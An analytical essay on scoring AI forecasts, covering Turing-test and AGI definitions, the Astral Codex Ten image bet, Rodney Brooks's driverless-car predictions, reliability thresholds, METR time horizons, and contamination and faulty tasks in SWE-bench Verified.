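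The forecast "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029" doesn't specify which version of the test counts. Turing didn't say whether the interrogators should be experts or how to motivate them, and there is no agreed version to use instead. When the 2025 results came out, a reader commenting under *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted stricter conditions before anyone called it a pass. The forecast is too loose for anyone to show that the reader was wrong. The forecaster should have named a version. One Metaculus question, for example, specifies a two-hour test with images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to unmask the machine, according to Longterm Wiki. Results from a five-minute chat are weak evidence of whether a machine would pass that test.

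Finally, some people expected that a machine that could pass the Turing test could also think. Jones and Bergen provide good evidence that the test was a poor proxy for thinking. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but in these experiments only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators were often right when they picked a witness as human *because* it didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Computers had become good at intellectual tasks, so interrogators looked for other signs of a person. Jones and Bergen don't dismiss passing as a set of tricks, though, since a model has to seem more human than the real person about half the time.

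Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* treats this as a forecast about the general public. The forecast amounts to a prediction that the AI effect would fade. Scoring it would require surveying how people use the word "thinking", much like the Gallup poll that Turing had called an absurd way to find out whether machines think. Searle was still objecting in 1996, four years before the forecast came due, when he answered "Baloney" to Simon's claim that Deep Blue was thinking.

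### The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI

Since 2020, forecasters on Metaculus have been predicting when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. The question avoids arguments about what intelligence is by listing four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a single system must

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the machine has to convince judges that the human is the AI;
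- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

Each part of the list is open to dispute, even though the list looks precise. Nobody ever won the Loebner Silver Prize, and the contest no longer runs, so whoever scores the forecast must decide what kind of test would count as equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest condition because it is the only adversarial one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook the human for the machine in most games against GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but the question requires a system to pass "reliably", and 59% may not be enough.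 A determined interrogator could also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids.

The exam condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This limit is meant to stop a model from memorizing answers, but leading models have probably seen many more exams, and developers seldom publish the details. A model could therefore have the mathematical ability and still fail the condition, or people outside the company could be unable to tell whether it passed.

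The system also has to be "unified". According to the question's text, which Matuschak reproduces, it should be able to discuss its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in a game, and shouldn't be a bundle of specialized parts. However, a developer could train one model specifically on exam problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game, and the result might satisfy the wording without being general in any useful sense.

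The proxy can also be too strict. A model could reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, as Gemini Deep Think did in July 2025, and still not qualify because nobody had documented it playing an old video game. A forecaster who expected weakly general AI by 2025 might then be wrong under the criteria but right as most people understand the term, or the reverse.

This gap affected a related market on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. When *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The market's creator linked to the Metaculus question but would resolve the market to yes only if "industry experts" agreed. One trader treated the market as a forecast of the four Metaculus tests and bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement. Another focused on the experts' judgment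 and refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

### The image-generation bet

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with a commenter called Vitor. Image generators at the time could draw all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the description put it on a fox. Vitor thought these errors showed a lack of real understanding, while Alexander thought better models would fix them.

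Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, such as an astronaut "holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten images was right "in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. If Alexander and his opponent disagreed, the independent writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

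Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in his Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the images, and Alexander withdrew the claim.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge | 1 |
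| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong reader | 4 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, looking back | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Judges disagreed about the prompts even though the prompts were specific. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the "red" basketballs looked orange. The graders also had to decide whether the top hat in one prompt belonged on the man or the cat, and chose the cat. In 2025, Gwern accepted a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

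Alexander's claim in 2022 was premature. The terms required every detail to be right, and Surge judged that one llama had something more like a globe than a bell on its tail. By June 2025 he had clearly won. But he opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly. That is a much larger claim than getting three prompts right.

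In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus made the best case against the larger claim. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but argued that developers might have trained on the five prompts or on similar pictures, since the prompts had been public for three years, and that new prompts still caused trouble. ChatGPT 4o failed all four times he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus had written in June 2022 that the general ability mattered more than particular prompts, so he didn't invent this objection after the fact.

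This is a fair objection to a poor proxy, but it has weaknesses. Marcus looked for failures and reported half a dozen, along with one success, so readers can't calculate how often the model failed. He also cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which ARC Prize has since verified a score of 95.8%. His new forecast is that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The forecast has a date, but it needs a definition of "easy", such as how many prompts a tester may try in an hour. In April 2026, Willison (2026) showed a newer model's picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle. The picture is impressive, but a single picture, good or bad, can't settle whether Marcus is right.

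### When the bar gets lower

Enthusiasts also move goalposts, as Alexander did in September 2022, though sceptics usually get the blame. The temptation is strong with AGI, because anyone can adopt a definition that existing systems nearly meet. A company can then say it has built AGI, and a forecaster can claim to have been right about the date.

A resolution rule can allow this. Metaculus's companion question about the first "general" system demands more than the "weakly general" one. Manifold reproduces the three ways the companion question can resolve, one of which is a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. The word "credible" offers some protection, but a company that reads the criteria generously could still make the question resolve earlier. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76%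 chance that a system could satisfy even this question without deserving the name AGI.

In autumn 2026, two of Google DeepMind's co-founders gave forecasts for AGI that sound alike but define it differently. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, at 65% before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by about late 2029, but he means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Almost no human could do that, so a system could easily qualify as Minimal AGI and still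 fail the test.

| What happens | Legg's event | Hassabis's event |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the typical human range in 2027 and the full range in 2029 | Happened in time | Happened in time |
| AI reaches the typical range in 2027 but not the full range by the end of 2029 | Happened in time | Did not |
| AI reaches the typical range in 2028 and the full range in 2029 | Did not | Happened in time |

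A scorer who records both forecasts as "AGI soon" and applies a single definition to them will misjudge one of the forecasters. If AI reaches the typical range but goes no further by the end of 2027, Legg's squared error is 0.12 under his own definition and 0.42 under Hassabis's. Hassabis gave no probability, so his forecast can't receive a Brier score.

News reports can also make a forecast easier to satisfy. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), which covers Hassabis's interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, describes AGI as *close* to human level. If such a system arrives in 2028, someone who has read only that article could reasonably think Hassabis was right.

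### Naming a judge in advance

Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on whose verdict will count. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. A clear statement from Bostrom settles the question, so nobody has to define AGI or choose a benchmark, and neither side can change the standard later.

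The price is that people are now forecasting Bostrom as well as AI. If $g$ is the chance that AGI, as the forecaster understands it, exists by 2030, then

$$P(\text{Bostrom affirms}) = g\,a + (1-g)\,f$$

where $a$ is the chance that he affirms it if it exists and $f$ is the chance that he affirms it if it doesn't. Suppose $f$ is zero. An answer of 9% could come from someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance and Bostrom would almost certainly recognize it, or from someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance and Bostrom would probably hesitate. The forecasts therefore can't tell us how likely either group thought AGI was. Bostrom may also change his own definition as AI improves, which would bring the AI effect back through the judge.

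Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether a model would succeed "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" that year. The community forecast stood at 90%, but Chen counted only two correct prompts and the question resolved to no. Some traders in a similar market were furious with him. Forecasters may have been right about how good the pictures would be and wrong about how strict Chen was, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

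Judges can also become unavailable. When Alexander wanted a verdict on the late-2024 images, he couldn't reach Chen, whose company had become very successful, but the bet still had Gwern as a judge. The Metaculus companion question allows for a committee of its author and two AI experts chosen by the author. This reduces the dependence on any one expert but leaves the author with a lot of influence. Naming a backup judge is an easy precaution. It would help even more to have the judge grade a few borderline examples before anyone makes a forecast, as Chen's staff could have done with orange basketballs in 2022.

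## One demonstration or reliable use

A judge deciding whether AI "can" do something needs to know how well, how often and at what cost. Depending on the standard, a computer could drive a car in 1987 or still can't. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same future can name dates decades apart because they have different thresholds in mind.

### Six thresholds for one ability

Brooks recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. The table applies six common thresholds to driving, starting with this demonstration.

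| Threshold | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One success | The Munich van drives itself on a freeway | 1987 |
| A published result | Dickmanns's team presents the work in a talk | 1987 |
| Success at a stated rate | Depends on the rate, and people seldom name one | Unclear |
| A product on sale | The public can hail a taxi with no driver in a suburb of Phoenix | October 2020 |
| Wide use | Waymo, a sister company of Google, serves 14 cities | September 2026, or not yet |
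| Cheaper than human labour | No company has shown this | After 2026, if ever |

The top two dates coincide because academics like to talk about their work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls hearing the talk. But a company can keep a success secret for months.

People can disagree even about what counts as "one success". The van had people in it who could take over, and Brooks reports unoccupied cars on public roads only from late 2017, thirty years later. A company can also withdraw a product after launching it. Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until late 2023, when GM suspended the service after one car dragged an injured pedestrian. GM closed Cruise a year later.

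Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a date for each threshold. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would come no earlier than 2026 as a laboratory demonstration, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one. For a conversational agent that remembers long-term context, he allowed only two years between demonstration and deployment, because people already had smart speakers at home, which left less to build after the demonstration.

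### Driverless cars, forecast and delivered

Optimistic forecasts about self-driving cars long predate the technology. At the 1939 World's Fair, GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) paraphrases a 2015 forecast by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who expected a fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 and regulators' approval by 2021. In April 2019, he said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020.

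The actual rollout was slower. Waymo started carrying a restricted group of customers without a driver in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, in 2019 and opened the service to the public in October 2020. It was then aiming for 100 rides a week by the end of the year (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, 2021). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Early that month it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

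Waymo may still not be a good business. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division contains other ventures too, so Waymo's own loss differs and may be smaller, but these figures don't show that Waymo is profitable.

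The looser threshold used below is that passengers can ride with nobody in the front seats, and the stricter one is that the service makes money and needs no remote helpers.

| Forecast | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 1939: autonomous vehicles by 1960 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Musk, 2015: a fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019: a million robo-taxis in 2020 | Wrong (there were none) | Wrong |
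| Brooks, 2018: first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops, no earlier than 2022 | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city | Right |
| Brooks, 2018: such services in ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks, 2018: a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, no earlier than 2032 | Wrong by about eight years, if Waymo's stops are flexible enough | Still open |
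| Brooks, 2018: services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Still open | Still open |

Accepting one demonstration instead of reliable use doesn't make any of the optimists' forecasts correct. Musk can't blame slow regulators for missing his 2018 date either, since he gave a separate, later date for regulatory approval. The choice of threshold matters only for Brooks, and mostly for one of his forecasts.

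Brooks also tracks a list of forecasts that industry leaders had made by 2017. By January 2022, 17 of the 23 had come due, and by his reckoning none had come true. In January 2026 he counted 18 of 20 due, and still none had come true. The list's length has varied slightly (it had 21 forecasts in 2021, when he mentioned that a couple more didn't fit on his slide), but a few more or fewer wouldn't change a score of zero.

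### How Brooks grades himself

Brooks introduced his 2018 predictions by stating his threshold. They were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and the test for driverless taxis was whether their owners were making money. Each January he colours a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

Most of Brooks's predictions say "no earlier than" some year. They fail only if the event happens before then, so a forecaster who doubts everything will score well until there is a breakthrough. Brooks recognizes this problem. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that freeway lanes for driverless cars and self-parking garages would take a while, given that nobody was working on them. He changed the colour of the freeway-lane prediction to mark himself as too optimistic.

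The 2032 forecast is the hard one to score. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats Brooks's admission from a year earlier that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" what he forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He objects that humans are still in the loop and that the cars choose where to stop. He calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing" and uses it when companies appear to have delivered what he doubted, but in a different way.

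Brooks published his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), in the middle of the year. It describes three groups of people who support Waymo rides: agents who talk to customers, staff who send the car instructions such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors left open. Brooks also settled seven predictions before their dates arrived. He counted six as right and conceded he had been too optimistic about the seventh, on space tourism. That leaves 19 open, none due before 2030.

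Critics in online discussions of the 2026 scorecard say that Brooks changes his criteria after making a prediction. One wrote that he could go on claiming to be right until Waymo cut its cars off from the internet and proved that they never needed help. Another complained that he rules out home robots for reasons, such as safety around children, that his prediction never mentioned. A defender in the thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* replied that a prediction's value doesn't lie mainly in whether it gets a yes or a no. That may be true, but it does little to defend a scorecard, which is meant to give those answers.

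Brooks's critics judge him more harshly on remote helpers than the record warrants. In January 2019, before any driverless service existed, *predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) said that driverless means no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the condition later to escape a bad result. It is less clear that Waymo breaks the condition, because its staff advise the car instead of steering it, and Brooks himself says the two are different.

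He also treats remote helpers inconsistently. For the 50-city forecast, he now counts services that use them and argues that he will be right anyway. This is good practice because it tests the forecast under a reading that doesn't favour him. But if he did the same for the 2032 forecast, its outcome would depend entirely on how flexible Waymo's stops are. For that forecast, he would do better to rely on his original text, which requires a viable business, than on the use of helpers.

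Brooks also scored the 50-city forecast 18 months early, when he didn't have to. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and thought it couldn't then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo had 14 by early September, though he will probably still be right.

His grading looks weakest on a prediction about research. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he wrote that the candidates, which included the transformer networks behind today's chatbots, all seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if nothing else came he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". Four years later he named large language models as the next big thing and called the prediction correct, though it was not correct by the standard he set in 2022.

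The tables also contain a smaller error. The date in the first-taxi forecast was 2022 in the original and in the January 2021 scorecard, but it is 2021 in every later scorecard examined here, although Brooks says he hasn't altered that column. This looks like a copying error and wouldn't change his verdict, but anyone scoring from the current page would be grading an easier forecast than the one he made.

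### What 99% reliability buys

A demonstration can be impressive and still be far from useful because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole thing. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
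| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a task ten times as long with the same reliability, an AI must make about a tenth as many errors per step. Each row of the table can represent years of engineering, but a video of one successful run looks much the same in every row.

Brooks reports a belief that Waymo's cars request human advice every few miles, though the company doesn't publish the rate. If they did so at random, once every five miles on average, a car would complete about 37% of five-mile rides without help. Passengers wouldn't notice the requests, because a person would answer and the ride would continue. A scorer could therefore correctly say either that the software alone completes a minority of rides or that the service completes nearly all of them.

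Real errors are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the chance of finishing a task. If an AI gets 99% of steps right and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Errors may also cluster. If the AI gets every step wrong in the hardest 1% of tasks and every step right in the rest, its average per step is still 99%, but it completes 99 tasks out of 100.

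Failures do more harm when many happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A team large enough for requests that arrive at random was too small for this surge. Reliability measured the week before would have been much higher.

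### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the success rate in its measurement. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the time people need increases. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

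| Model | METR's first estimate at 50% | At 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |

Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the length of tasks a model could complete with 50% reliability but was slightly behind its rival at 80%, so whether AI had advanced that month depended on the threshold. The estimates are rough, and METR's range for Opus 4.5 at 50% ran from under two hours to over twenty. Later models have scored much higher. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours at 50%. The range was 6 to 98 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model.

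METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run. At that pace, a fivefold gap means models need about 16 more months to do at 80% reliability what they already do at 50%, and an elevenfold gap means two years. Someone who forecast in early 2025 that AI would handle two-hour programming tasks by December was right at the 50% threshold but more than a year early at the 80% threshold.

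These ratios also provide a check on the independence assumption. If a model failed at a constant rate for every minute of work, its success rate on a task of length $t$ would be

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32h$, so the ratio between the horizons would be about 3. METR's ratios are all larger. Models fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for them. It also means that the simple formula is too generous at high reliability. For Opus 4.5 it would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR measured.

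A model with a 50% horizon of one hour may nearly always succeed at half the tasks of that length and nearly always fail at the other half, rather than have an even chance on each. In that case, retrying a failed task will rarely help.

### Which threshold should count

Some people think capability forecasts should be judged by what is technically possible. Wide use also depends on prices, laws, liability and habit, and they think a forecaster who understood the technology shouldn't be marked down for those. Brooks supplies an example in IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet. Engineers had defined it by 1996, and there was no technical obstacle to using it, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and about 20% of traffic, depending on the category. That low share doesn't show that computers in 2017 were incapable of using it.

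For some tasks, such as proving a theorem, a model only needs to succeed once. If it succeeds in one attempt out of ten and a program can recognise a correct answer, 22 independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 90% of the time.

The opposing view is that a capability doesn't count as achieved until people can rely on it. Brooks argues that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers. The people who stage a demonstration also choose its conditions. In Cruise's first driverless pick-up in San Francisco, in late 2021, the passenger was an employee, and two other employees talked to him through the car. A taxi driver deciding whether to retrain, or a city planning its bus routes, learns very little from such a demonstration.

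Both sides are right, but about different tasks, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can spot it in time. First success is a reasonable threshold for mathematics, where a wrong proof wastes some computing time and can be discarded, but a poor one for driving, where a collision can't be undone. First success also matters for break-ins to computer networks, because an attacker can often fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

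A scorer should still use the threshold that the forecaster named. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that an AI will do a task once by 2030 and a 30% chance that businesses will rely on it by then. If the demonstration comes and the reliable use doesn't, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09. A critic who scores the 90% against reliable use gets 0.81, but the forecaster never gave reliable use a 90% chance. The forecaster can't change the threshold either. In July 2020 Musk predicted "level 5" autonomy that year, which by definition means driving without human help in any place and any weather. Robotaxis confined to certain areas are level 4, so he can't count them as a near miss. Cotra worded her birthday-party task in terms of what AI could do, so a scorer has to judge it on that basis.

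Many forecasts name no threshold, or use a word like "feasible", as the 2016 survey of AI researchers did. The surrounding text sometimes shows which threshold was meant. A forecast in an essay about unemployment must mean something close to reliable and affordable use, and one in an essay about dangerous capabilities probably means the first success. Where the text doesn't make this clear, the scorer can list the date at which AI passed each threshold and report the forecast's error against each. If two rival forecasts both omit the threshold, the scorer should at least judge them against the same one. Comparing an optimist's date with the first profitable service and a sceptic's with the first demonstration would tend to make the optimist look too early and the sceptic too late, whatever they had meant.

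## Benchmarks as the measure of what happened

A forecaster can avoid words like "feasible" by predicting a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. But a forecast such as "A model will score above 90% on this test by 31 December" still needs a judge, because the scorer may find several numbers, or find that the test has changed since the forecast. The scorer's choice of which number or version to use can affect the result more than the forecaster's own error.

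### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025, in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers. Epoch AI later published the results with the organisers.

Five questions were each about the best score on a different benchmark. RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a solution by human experts gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python software. Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

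| Question | Figure when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

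(Two starting figures rose during the survey because OpenAI announced its o3 model.)

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five benchmarks and was almost exact on two of them, but the FrontierMath result was partly due to luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median forecast below 24%, a score that o3 had already reached by the end of 2024, according to the organisers' mid-year update, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). People who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. Pooling forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high happened to give a median of 40%.

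Revenue was the biggest miss. Part of the error came from the survey's starting point, an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which from the December figure would have given about $22 billion. That would have closed only two-fifths of the gap between forecast and outcome, so most of the error was a real underestimate of growth. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the respondents' forecasts.

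The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The company's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated four kinds of risk from low to critical.

| Risk area | Rise asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
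| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored |

Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that their good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that date. That inference is weak because respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well, so accuracy on next year's scores can't show which group is right about the long run.

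### Contamination and how people detect it

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering answers instead of working them out. Investigators can check for contamination by writing a new test of the same kind, which the model can't have seen, and comparing the scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on the old test and 72% on the new one, and people who take both do 3 points worse on the new one. The new test is then slightly harder, and contamination might explain the remaining 5 points or so. The tests also need to be large, because an 8-point gap could easily be chance with 100 questions in each test but probably isn't with 500.

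ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, guards against contamination by reporting top scores only on tasks it keeps off the internet, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. But a lower score on hidden tasks doesn't prove that a model memorised the public ones. On the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, possibly because the public tasks are easier.

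The other approach is to check whether a model can reproduce text it should never have seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) did this for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 public software projects. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the bug description and the original programmer's fix. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to get another model to reveal details of the task by varying its prompts. A judge model rated how much the second model revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

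OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

This method shows exposure but doesn't measure how much it raised the score. OpenAI reported that models that had been exposed to a problem were more likely to solve it, but didn't give the effect in percentage points. It also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were close to impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the description didn't, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

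Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months (6 points). Subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because earlier models may have memorized some of the same answers and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some. But contamination was clearly large enough to matter for a forecast about a year's progress.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, for instance by giving a model thousands of similar bugs to fix. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. These efforts don't justify changing the outcome of a forecast about the score, since forecasters could anticipate them, and several did. They are a problem when someone uses the score to judge a forecast about how well AI will write software in general.

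### Faulty questions

Faulty questions usually lower benchmark scores, whereas contamination raises them. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to three bugs when the description covered only one.

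That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 84%, so the survey's forecast of 88% could not have come true without contamination. Epoch AI had doubted that faults held scores down to about 80%. It cited estimates that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and pointed out that at least one model had solved 87% of the benchmark's tasks at some point. OpenAI's finding suggests that some of those solutions may have come from memory.

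Suppose the model with the record score of 80.9% also solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks. Without the faulty tasks, it would have solved roughly 373 out of 418, or 89%, almost exactly what the survey predicted. The true figure is uncertain, because memory may have helped with sound tasks too, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Still, faults in the test, more than poor judgement, may explain why forecasters are usually considered too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

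### Results that don't count and results nobody published

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was the best of five attempts at each task, and that AI Digest accepted only single attempts. AI Digest excluded multiple attempts because an engineer fixing a real bug can't run the hidden tests to find out which of five fixes works. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and has a 30% chance per attempt on each of the rest would score 65% with one attempt and 92% with five.

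AI Digest was right to exclude the result, but people had already used it to make their forecasts. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Someone who started from 71.7% and predicted 88% expected a gain of about 16 points over the year, and the eligible score rose by 19. So some respondents may have judged the pace about right but started from the wrong number.

The same figure seems to have affected the scenario *AI 2027*, which started from 72% and forecast 85% for mid-2025. The best score turned out to be 74.5%, and the AI Futures Project called progress "surprisingly slow". Measured from 62%, the gain was 12.5 points instead of 2.5, so progress looks much faster, though the forecast was still too high.

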